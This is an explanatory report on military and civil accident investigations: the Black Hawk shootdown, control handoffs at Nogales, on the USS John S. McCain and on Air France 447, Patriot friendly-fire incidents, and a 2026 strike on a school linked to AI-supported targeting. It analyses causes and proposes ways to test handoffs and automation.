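Investigators never explained why the fighters' Mode IV checks did not identify the Black Hawks as friendly. According to GAO, tests a few days later found no problem with the lead fighter's equipment, but the wingman's could not display Mode IV signals from the test set. Two laboratories then took the equipment apart and reported nothing that would have affected its performance. Fire or impact had destroyed one helicopter's transponder. The other had been switched on, but the laboratory could not establish whether it was fully working. On the day of the shootdown,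 the lead pilot reported a positive Mode IV reply at first contact, but nine days later he said it had lasted only a second and called it an anomaly.

The board's president blamed the missing Mode I reply on the helicopters' use of code 42. GAO rejected this explanation, citing an Air Force analysis that found the fighters should have displayed any Mode I reply, regardless of the code, at the settings the pilots said they had used. The AWACS was receiving Mode I replies from the helicopters during the same minutes. Either the pilots misremembered their settings or something else kept the replies from reaching their displays or appearing on them. Leveson and colleagues apply GAO's correction to Mode IV, but GAO made it about Mode I. GAO could not explain the Mode IV result either.

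If people count as components, several also failed to meet written standards. Standing orders required pilots to report any intercept of an unidentified aircraft to the airborne command element, and the board had evidence that both pilots had read those orders. The wingman did not tell his leader that he could not identify the helicopters. The AWACS crew did not pass on what it knew.

The phrase "failure without failed components" describes the conflict over radios and handoffs well, since every radio worked and each controller dealt with the aircraft that custom assigned to him. It doesn't describe the whole accident. A team-level failure can also occur alongside a faulty part, and a bench test might have found a fault in the wingman's display before he took off.

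### Competing explanations

The accident board described a chain of events that began with the task force's failure to give clear guidance, continued with poor integration of Army and Air Force flights and mistakes by the AWACS crew, and ended when the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and his wingman did not speak up. An Air Force task force later gave a much narrower explanation based on crew performance: the AWACS crew had not provided an accurate picture, and the pilots had misidentified their target.

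GAO accepted the board's account of the chain of events but found that the board's report had left out information that reflected badly on the pilots. The report did not discuss their duty to contact the officer serving as airborne command element. It also repeated a former commander's claim that this officer had no decision-making authority, although the board had better-informed testimony that he could stop an engagement. About a week before the shootdown, an officer in the same role had ordered F-15 pilots to break off an intercept of an Iraqi aircraft, and at first they ignored him. The director of operations then told the F-15 squadron's representative that the airborne command element's word was final. The board did not know about this instruction.

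Officials also told GAO that the pilots had no reason to hurry. The helicopters were flying away from the security zone, and the mission director said the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the no-fly zone. The task force's commander attributed some of the haste to rivalry with F-16 pilots, who were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. Leveson is more cautious about motive, because no investigator can establish it and the pilots had good reason to protect themselves in their testimony.

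Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains the accident through *practical drift*, in which units gradually replace written procedures with local habits that suit their own work, while still expecting other units to follow the written rules. This may do no harm until the units suddenly depend on each other. The explanation fits the actions of the airborne command element, who waited for a request that the orders required. The board's legal adviser told GAO that such requests might not have been common practice among F-15 pilots.

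Sometimes there was no written procedure to drift from, so drift does not explain everything. The task force had never written a handoff procedure for helicopters or put Black Hawks on the list for ordinary radio mode. Snook attributes the missed handoff to a broken computer terminal that interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues dispute this, arguing that en-route controllers normally kept the helicopters even when the two controllers sat side by side. Their explanation is that the Army and the Air Force had separate chains of control that met only near the top, so nobody lower down could see that the arrangements conflicted.

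The explanations suggest different remedies. If the main problem was discipline, commanders should supervise fighter pilots more closely, but closer supervision would not have put the helicopters on the pilots' schedule. If the main problem was the control structure, commanders should connect the two services, but a pilot in a hurry might still have fired. GAO thought it difficult to predict whether a call to the airborne command element would have changed the outcome. The officer in that role was wrong about where the helicopters were, so he might not have recognised them, although a request for permission would at least have delayed the shooting.

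An Air Combat Command official counted more than 130 mistakes, but none of these accounts can show how much each mistake raised the risk. Some, such as keeping helicopters with the en-route controller, were apparently also normal on days without an accident.

### What changed afterwards

The military began making changes the next day. Commanders tightened the rules for engaging Iraqi helicopters, put Black Hawk flight times on the daily schedule and required a confirmed Mode IV check before any coalition aircraft entered the zone. The Army painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades to make them easier to recognise from above.

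Other changes dealt with the conflict between procedures. Helicopter crews had to monitor the zone's common frequency and use its identification code. Until the Army had fitted compatible radios, fighter pilots had to stay on ordinary frequencies that the helicopters could receive, giving up some protection against jamming. Outside the short route to Zakhu, helicopters could fly in the zone only under AWACS control. Their crews had to confirm radio contact at least every 20 minutes in flight and, if they lost it, climb until they regained it. The task force also got an F-15 pilot on its staff, which its commander had requested unsuccessfully before the accident.

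The Air Force recertified all AWACS crews by October 1994 and increased their number from 28 to 40 by August 1996. It also improved training in recognising aircraft. GAO reported these changes but did not evaluate whether they were appropriate. Because commanders made so many changes at once, even a long period without another shootdown would not show which ones worked.

Investigators also examined the conduct of 14 officers for possible discipline. Only the AWACS senior director was court-martialed, and he was acquitted. Most of the others received letters of reprimand or milder criticism. The threat of prosecution probably made the evidence less reliable, because witnesses had reason to describe their beliefs and radio calls in the way that helped them most.

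### Which exercises could have exposed the conflict

The AWACS crew rehearsed before deployment, but the rehearsal could not have revealed that controllers might lose track of Army helicopters, because the simulation included none. The crew completed one simulator session instead of the required two, and some members were absent. The maps and rules of engagement were out of date, and the list of friendly aircraft did not include Black Hawks. A second session with the same scenario would not have revealed the problem either.

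The coalition had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident, but this record also could not show that the operation was safe. By the 3/n rule, it is compatible with a risk as high as 0.3 percent a day, or about one accident a year.

After the shootdown, the board flew F-15s past Black Hawks to recreate the visual check. The test pilots could not identify the helicopters or see any of the six American flags on each one. The Air Force could have run this test beforehand and learned that its last safeguard was weak. But the test involved only a pilot and a target, so it would not have revealed the conflict over frequencies, handoffs and schedules.

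Exposing that conflict would have required a joint flight in which each unit followed its usual habits. Black Hawks would enter before the sweep, keep their usual frequency and code, and fly past Zakhu into the mountains. F-15 pilots with their normal briefing and no live missiles would then sweep the zone, guided by an AWACS crew new to the operation. Testers would record whether the pilots learned that the helicopters were friendly before they would have fired. During the flight, they would also ask each controller where the helicopters were and who was controlling them.

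A test scripted from the standing orders would probably have gone well. The helicopters would have waited for the fighter sweep and changed their radio frequency and identification code, and the F-15 pilots would have called the airborne command element. The testers would have confirmed that the written procedures worked, even though crews were not using them.

A meeting could have revealed part of the problem at much less cost. If a Black Hawk pilot, an F-15 pilot and an AWACS controller had each said which frequency they would use, they might have noticed that the two pilots could not talk to each other. According to testimony in a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown, helicopter pilots had already complained in October 1993 that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often. They asked for a way to communicate with the fighters, but the Army fitted new radios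 only after the accident.

Testers could not have relied on the joint flight to reproduce the F-15 pilots' haste, because pilots who carry no live missiles and know they are in an exercise have no chance of a real kill. They also could not have counted on the Mode IV fault appearing, since investigators failed to explain it even after re-enactments with the same F-15s. But testers could have asked a helicopter crew to switch off its transponder partway through the intercept to see how the pilots responded to a missing reply.

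## Accident investigation: transfers of control between crews and automated systems

In the Black Hawk shootdown, the en-route controller never handed the helicopters over to the zone controller. Three later accidents each began with a transfer of control inside a single control room, bridge or cockpit, among people who could hear each other. Investigators of these three accidents had recordings of the controls, so they could compare who was in control with who the crew thought was.

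### The steps of a handoff

Suppose crew A is flying a drone and crew B is about to take over from another ground station. A careful handoff has five steps.

| Step | What happens | Who has authority | What can happen if a message is lost or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Crew B sets its controls to agree with crew A's | A | Crew B copies out-of-date settings and later takes over with them |
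| Offer | Crew A asks crew B to take over | A | Crew A expects crew B to act, but crew B doesn't know about the handoff |
| Accept | Crew B agrees | A | Crew B believes it is in control while crew A is still flying |
| Confirm | The drone switches to crew B's commands and reports this to both stations | B | Crew B has control without knowing it and leaves the controls alone |
| Release | Crew A stops sending commands and tells crew B | B | Crew B can't tell whether crew A has stopped |

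A transfer of control can have three bad outcomes. *Nobody is in control* if crew A gives up control before crew B takes over, or if crew B has authority without knowing it. *Two parties are in control* if both crews send commands and the drone acts on both. *The wrong party is in control* if the drone responds only to the crew that was not supposed to have control. The outcome can differ for each function, because one crew may control the engine while the other controls the steering.

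More confirmations can't remove the risk, because whoever sends the last message can't know that it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem. Designers therefore have to decide what the drone will do if the exchange breaks off halfway, and both crews have to know what that will be.

### Nogales: a lever with two functions

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a ground control station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. Each had a "condition lever" whose function depended on whether that console was flying the aircraft. On the pilot's console, the forward position opened the engine's fuel valve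 and the middle position closed it. On the camera operator's console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris, and the middle position, where operators usually left it, locked the iris.

Soon after the pilot began his second turn at the controls that night, his console froze, and he decided to fly from the camera operator's console. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and matching lever positions on the two consoles before the switch. Instead, the camera operator left the station, and the pilot, who later said he had been in a hurry, switched without using the checklist. The lever on the second console was still in the middle position, so the transfer shut off the engine's fuel.

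An engine-out warning appeared four seconds later, but the pilot knew only that the aircraft was losing height. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the border agency, explains why the fault was hard to recognise. The main display on the second console wasn't showing engine data, because camera operators didn't use that data. The warning was on a different display, among other highlighted messages that the software did not rank by urgency. Every fault set off the same tone, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite link had failed.

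The pilot thought the second console had frozen too. He and the technician cut the radio link so the drone would fly its *lost-link profile*, a route it follows automatically when it receives no commands. In effect, this was another handoff, from the crew to the aircraft's software, and again the settings were wrong. The software could steer the aircraft but could not reopen the fuel valve. Its lost-link altitude was also too low for the area, because nobody had updated the value another pilot had entered at the start of the mission. Without engine power, the drone shut down its satellite link and transponder to save its batteries, then descended out of the ground antenna's line of sight. An instructor arrived from a nearby hangar and noticed that the levers were in the wrong positions, but by then the crew could no longer contact the aircraft.

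The intended pilot was in control after the switch between consoles, so the failure was in the matching step, not in who had authority. After the crew cut the link, nobody could control the fuel valve.

The console freeze was an ordinary equipment fault. A log in the station listed 16 such freezes since December 2005, and investigators could not reproduce them in tests. But the second console was working, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. A bench test of the second console would have shown that its lever worked as designed in both roles.

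The Board named two probable causes, the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor from the control station. The border agency had approved him to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. Following the checklist would have prevented the crash, but a second case suggests that the design made the mistake more likely. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar drone flown by the US Coast Guard also shut down after a switch of operating positions, although that crew restarted it. In its letter, the Board warns that giving one lever two functions can create an unsafe condition when crews don't follow procedures. The pilot's experience may also have contributed. He had 519 hours on the older Predator A, whose console had no condition lever to match, and only 27 on the Predator B. According to the Board, he had not completed the training events on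 handover procedures.

After the crash, the Board learned of a proposal to block any transfer while the levers are in different positions. It couldn't assess the change because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. Testers would need to try such a block with the first console frozen. If a frozen console sends an old lever position, or none at all, the block might prevent the crew from transferring control away from the failed console.

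### USS John S. McCain: steering moved along with the engines

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned left into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48, according to the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*. Unlike at Nogales, no equipment had failed. The NTSB's findings, as listed by the boating magazine PassageMaker, rule out any malfunction of the steering system.

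*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, reconstructs the sequence of events. The McCain's bridge had two main control stations, the helm and the lee helm. That morning the helmsman was both steering and setting the engine throttles. The steering was in *backup manual* mode, in which any station could take over steering without the agreement of the station that had it.

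The commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to control both the steering and the engines. He ordered the lee helm to take over the engines and left the steering with the helmsman. At about 5:20, while carrying out this order, someone moved the steering to the lee helm as well. The helmsman found he could no longer steer and reported a loss of steering. The lee helm could have steered the ship, but nobody there knew it. The ship had needed some right rudder to hold its course against the current, and without that rudder it began to turn left.

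The transfer also meant that the two throttles no longer moved together. When the commanding officer ordered a lower speed, the lee helmsman slowed only the left engine, which made the ship turn faster. Meanwhile, the crew had called on "aft steering", an auxiliary station for emergencies. Aft steering took control from the helm twice within 17 seconds, and during a steering test the crew there turned the rudder 33 degrees to the left. The tanker struck the destroyer a little over three minutes after the steering had moved to the lee helm.

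At first the wrong party had control of the steering without knowing it, so in effect nobody was in control. Repeated transfers of control to and from aft steering then probably added to the confusion. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes the crew's problem as confusion about "who had control of what". PassageMaker lists a finding that pressing an emergency override button on the bridge would have restored control and probably avoided the collision. Instead, the crew responded to the helmsman's report of a steering failure that had not occurred.

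The NTSB press release *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* states that backup manual mode removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. But if every transfer required consent, a ship could be left without steering when a station fails or its operator is hurt, because nobody there could consent. The Nogales pilot had to leave a failed console. A possible compromise is to let any station take control in an emergency but sound a distinctive signal at all of them when it does. Testers would then have to find out whether crews notice the signal when other alarms are sounding.

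The Board thought the transfer probably came from the lee helm station, but it is not clear who made it. In a blog post on the official reports, Soule notes that two sailors said they had been trying to transfer only thrust. Soule also found that sailors could qualify for the watch without demonstrating a transfer of control. The bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control, and several sailors had come from another ship with different steering controls.

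The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touch-screen controls made the crew's errors more likely. In August 2019, according to Professional Mariner, officials announced that the Navy would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls. Mechanical throttles should make it easier to see when two engines are at different settings, but crews would still need to be taught that someone at another station can take over the steering without asking.

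### Air France 447: control returned without an offer

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice in the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, had made the speed readings unreliable. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight-control system rejected the readings and disconnected the autopilot, as designed.

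The BEA, the French air accident bureau, reconstructed the events from the flight recorders. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two co-pilots were at the controls. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, and the co-pilot who was flying said, "I have the controls." It was clear who had authority, because he accepted control aloud and his colleague could hear him. But he had not been offered control beforehand, and he had no time to match his understanding of the flight to the aircraft's actual state. He had to work out what was happening from false speed readings. The controls also responded differently, because the computers had changed to a mode with fewer built-in protections.

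The pilot made large control movements and raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from about 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled. The speed on the left-hand display had been wrong for only 29 seconds, but the crew never recovered from the stall.

Later, it became unclear which pilot had control. At 2:11:37 the other co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took priority for his side-stick, the small stick each pilot uses to fly. The first pilot took priority back almost immediately without announcing it. In the last minute of the flight, when the aircraft had already been stalled for more than two minutes, the recorder registered both pilots moving their sticks at once. An Airbus of this type adds the two inputs together unless one pilot has taken priority, so one pilot can partly cancel the other's input.

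Investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributed the pilot's excessive first movements to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". The flight recorder data support the description of the movements, but the explanation is an inference because the pilot did not survive to explain them. Insufficient practice is another possible cause. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the BEA found that neither co-pilot had trained for hand flying at high altitude or for flying with questionable airspeed readings. But the BEA's own crew records list a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for both men during the previous training season. Both statements can be true if the exercise was not at cruising altitude, in which case the training record would have shown that each pilot had practised the failure, but not under the conditions in which he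 would face it.

### The drone boats of 2025

The US Navy had several mishaps with uncrewed boats in 2025, but the public accounts come from the press, not official investigations. In August, Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat built by the company BlackSea suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

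In July, during a separate test off California, a drone boat stalled and another hit it at speed while officials were trying to fix a software problem. One boat was BlackSea's and the other came from a competitor, Saronic. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (2025) reports that the moving boat rode over the other's foredeck and appeared to continue on its course. Viewers can't tell from the video whether anyone had tried to stop the moving boat.

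One unnamed source told Reuters that both incidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

Another incident, in May, involved software from the defence company Anduril. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel took until 9 the next morning to tow them to shore. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely, but four sailors raised warnings in a follow-up report. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) covered the incident, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces a passage about it.

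These accounts do not establish whether the incidents were plain software faults or failures of authority. One test is whether the same thing would have happened if everyone had known who controlled each function and how its controls were set. The Nogales console would still have frozen, so the freeze was a plain fault. But the engine would have kept running, because a pilot who knew what the lever would do could have moved it before switching consoles. On the McCain, the helmsman or the lee helmsman could have steered.

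For the towed boat, the answer depends on why it accelerated. If a programming error opened the throttle, the cause was a software fault. If the boat acted on a valid command from an operator or program that had no information about the tow, the problem was who had authority over the engine. Someone should have removed that operator's or program's control before the tow began. The boats that idled may have had faulty software, or they may have correctly rejected commands from a sender they weren't set to accept. To find out, investigators would need a log of each command, with its sender and the boat's response, and a record of what the people involved believed at the time.

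### Conditions to include in a test

A trial of handoffs should leave the receiving station as its previous user would normally leave it. At Nogales, that would have meant having a camera operator work for an hour and then get up without resetting the lever. If testers match the control positions on both consoles before the trial, they remove the condition that caused the accident. They should record whether the crew notices the mismatch before the transfer and, if not, how long it takes them to diagnose the resulting problem.

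Testers also need to transfer some functions without others. If a craft has three functions, and each can be controlled separately from either of two stations, there are eight (2³) possible arrangements. The crew may intend to use only two of them. Testers can set up the other six and ask each operator which functions they control. They should check whether settings change during a transfer, as they did when the McCain's throttles came unlinked.

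None of these accidents involved a message lost partway through a transfer between two crews, so the case for testing that condition comes from the five steps. Testers could block the offer, acceptance, confirmation and release in separate runs, then see what the craft does and who each crew thinks is in control. An STPA of the handoff could help them choose the most dangerous moments to interrupt it. The trial should also continue after the link fails, because a crew can't judge whether to give control to the software without knowing what it will do. The NTSB found that the pilots at Nogales did not know what path the aircraft would first take on its lost-link profile.

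Tests should include some transfers that happen while alarms are sounding and the crew is busy with something else. The Nogales pilot changed consoles because the first had failed, and the Air France pilots took over as their speed readings disappeared. Planned handoffs in quiet conditions would reveal little about how a crew would manage either situation. Testers could compare how crews handle the same transfer with and without a distracting fault, and with a general warning tone or a distinctive one.

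A trial should also include operators who know the previous version of the system well and have had only the standard conversion training. Armed forces often move people between versions. The Nogales pilot had done most of his drone flying on an older model, and some of the McCain's sailors had learned to steer on a different ship. A trial that used only operators who learned on the new console might miss mistakes caused by habits from the old one.

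## Accident investigation: air defence and AI-supported targeting

The crews at Nogales and on the McCain misunderstood their own controls. An air-defence crew can also misunderstand what its radar is tracking, and may have a minute or less to notice the mistake.

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The data in the ship's combat system were largely correct and showed the airliner climbing, but the crew came to believe it was descending towards them. The captain took it for an attacking fighter.

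A change of track number, which crews use to refer to a radar contact, may have contributed. The Vincennes had first given the airliner number 4474, while another American ship had given it 4131. When the ships' linked systems merged the two tracks, they kept 4131, and 4474 then went to a distant aircraft that was descending. In later reconstructions, the captain asked what 4474 was doing, meaning the airliner, and was told that it was descending. A test of tracking accuracy would have found no fault, because the system tracked both aircraft correctly.

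*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviewed two decades of human-factors assessments of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, found no mention of the Vincennes in these assessments, although Patriot and the ship's air defence system had many features in common.

### How Patriot came to fire automatically

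A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's engineers adapted the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where mistakes in identification are much more likely.

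When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no shootdowns. Hawley thinks this apparent success made the Army complacent. He urged caution about automatic mode in 1992, but his warning had no effect.

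Patriot also had a component failure in that war. At Dhahran, a software fault made its tracking calculation less accurate the longer the system ran, and a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, according to a GAO report quoted in an article on the AI Incident Database. A long enough test of the software alone could have revealed the fault.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriots shot down two of those aircraft, killing three people.

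These figures give two very different error rates. Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties, which a tester might consider an excellent false-alarm rate. But US units made only 11 engagements, and two of them (18 percent) were against friendly aircraft. The second rate is high because real targets were extremely rare, which is also why most of the invented aid's boxes were wrong on a quiet road. The Board estimates that Patriot radars had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely mistake could lead to a shootdown.

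### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second, ZG710, had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the shootdown.

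Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of a transponder reply. One class was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar and so threatens the battery. The criteria for this class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

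The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. A reply in encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented both the classification and the attack. The battery could not fall back on the simpler Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery had no direct link to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

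Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence says about one minute, while Hawley says less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The RAF inquiry found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew might have been able to wait for that if they had a minute, but probably not if they had only ten seconds.

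Waiting also went against the training of Patriot crews, who learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to recognising false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of the airspace had weakened. Bainbridge had described the same loss of skill among plant operators 20 years earlier.

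It is unclear how much the crew used their own judgement. In the British account, people launched the missile after checking for a transponder reply. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic, and Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the crew made the final decision, the launch was a commission error. Hawley argues that whether the crew or the system decided may matter little in practice, because an automated system with a poorly trained crew is effectively fully automated.

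McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, applied STAMP to the shootdown and found inadequate controls at every level of command. Battalion headquarters could have radioed the battery to narrow its missile criteria, and the crew could have entered the changes by hand. The RAF wing checked only Mode 4 before take-off, and nobody reported during the mission that ZG710 was not answering queries. The air command set speeds and heights for approaching the base without accounting for the Patriots' positions.

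McCarthy also compares the two crews' beliefs. The Tornado's crew thought their transponder was working, and the Patriot crew thought Mode 4 would be enough to identify a friendly aircraft. Each belief was reasonable given what that crew knew, but together they meant that nobody looked for another way to identify the Tornado. There was a procedure for flying with a failed transponder, but the aircrew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

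McCarthy worked largely from the published British and American summaries, so his account of what commanders were thinking is partly conjecture. For example, he suggests that battalion headquarters may have thought the battery could safely operate without a data link because Mode 4 would identify friendly aircraft, but only the people who made that decision could confirm this.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

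| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, they could not fire in either mode, so a crew could be wrong about the mode without noticing. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

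On this account, the shootdown is a clear case of mode confusion, and the new safety measure helped cause it. Hawley adds that there was no ballistic missile, only a false track produced by radar interference. When the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker to find the target, it found the F/A-18.

Central Command's summary of the investigation, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gave a different account. One battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the battery itself and the unit it was defending were the target. The matching reports made all three crews more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched.

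Two matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. Suppose each radar has a one in 1,000 chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. If the errors are independent, the chance that both show one is one in a million. But if most false tracks come from interference that affects both radars, then when one radar shows a false missile, the other usually will too. Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile, so the public cannot tell how much the second report should have counted.

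The accounts conflict on whether the command centre ordered a launch and whether the crews were tracking the F/A-18 or a missile that wasn't there. Hawley's own 2007 report describes the F/A-18 as misclassified and does not mention a false track. The command log and recorded radar data could settle both points, but neither account reproduces them. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not say which ones.

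### What Patriot's tests had left out

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests before the war had shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and neither training nor procedures covered it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but no test checked whether they could.

Part of the reason was that assessment methods had not kept up with the system. Hawley criticises his own profession, human factors, for continuing to study controls, display symbols and operators' opinions, much as it had when Patriot was closer to a manual system. When human performance problems did appear in tests, officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training issues to fix later.

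After the war, the Army tested new software meant to fix many of the problems. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still all too frequent, as were the conditions that led to them. He wrote in 2017 that such incidents continued in tests of later upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for, so a scripted test could have missed them.

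To recreate the Tornado case, testers would need a battery without its data link, a crew with ordinary training and a friendly aircraft with a failed transponder descending towards its base. They could compare crews who had practised recognising false alarms with crews who had not. For the F/A-18 case, they would introduce a false missile track while the launchers were on standby. In some runs, they could pause the simulation and ask the tactical director what would happen if the launchers went to ready.

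Trials would also need to include real attacks. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, but this takes time. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. Patriot units had no more ballistic missiles to shoot at in the campaign, so the new rule was never tested in combat. A crew that never fires in a trial would shoot down no friendly aircraft, so testers must also count the missiles that get through.

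### The school in Minab

In AI-supported targeting, software suggests targets and people decide which to strike. The pressure on those people can come from the number of targets, rather than from an approaching missile as in air defence.

On 28 February 2026, a missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran, killing an estimated 120 children. The strike and the building's use as a school are established, but the explanation for the strike rests largely on officials' accounts of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the inquiry, along with other press coverage. US investigators had already considered American forces likely responsible.

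According to these accounts, the United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but no one updated the database. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old.

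Other press reports say the military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting system that included Anthropic's Claude model, and that the software suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. The Decoder's headline links AI to the missed note, but its article gives no evidence that the software suggested this building. Without that evidence, the number of suggested targets does not show what caused this strike.

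One explanation for the mistake is human error and stale data. The target database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, before the military used AI to select targets on this scale, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. A planner working slowly with the same database could have made the same mistake. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

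The other reading is that AI set a pace that left no time to verify targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check took one person an hour, a thousand checks would occupy 125 people for an eight-hour shift. Shanahan said he could barely find people for targeting jobs even in 2017, and the Wall Street Journal reported that mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

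Target vetting is an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted them. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If commanders skipped it because there were too many targets, that would support the argument about tempo. If vetting took place but relied on the same database and old imagery, more time might not have saved the school.

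An outdated database entry is a component fault, and an audit that compared entries with recent imagery could have found it. The strike was also a failure of the wider joint system, because the warning held by one part of the military did not reach the part that needed it. We would need evidence about how people used the automation to call the strike a team-level failure in the narrower sense. Reviewers might, for example, have assumed that someone had already checked the building because it was on a computer-generated list. No public evidence shows that they did, so a bad database is currently a better-supported explanation than an error caused by working with AI.

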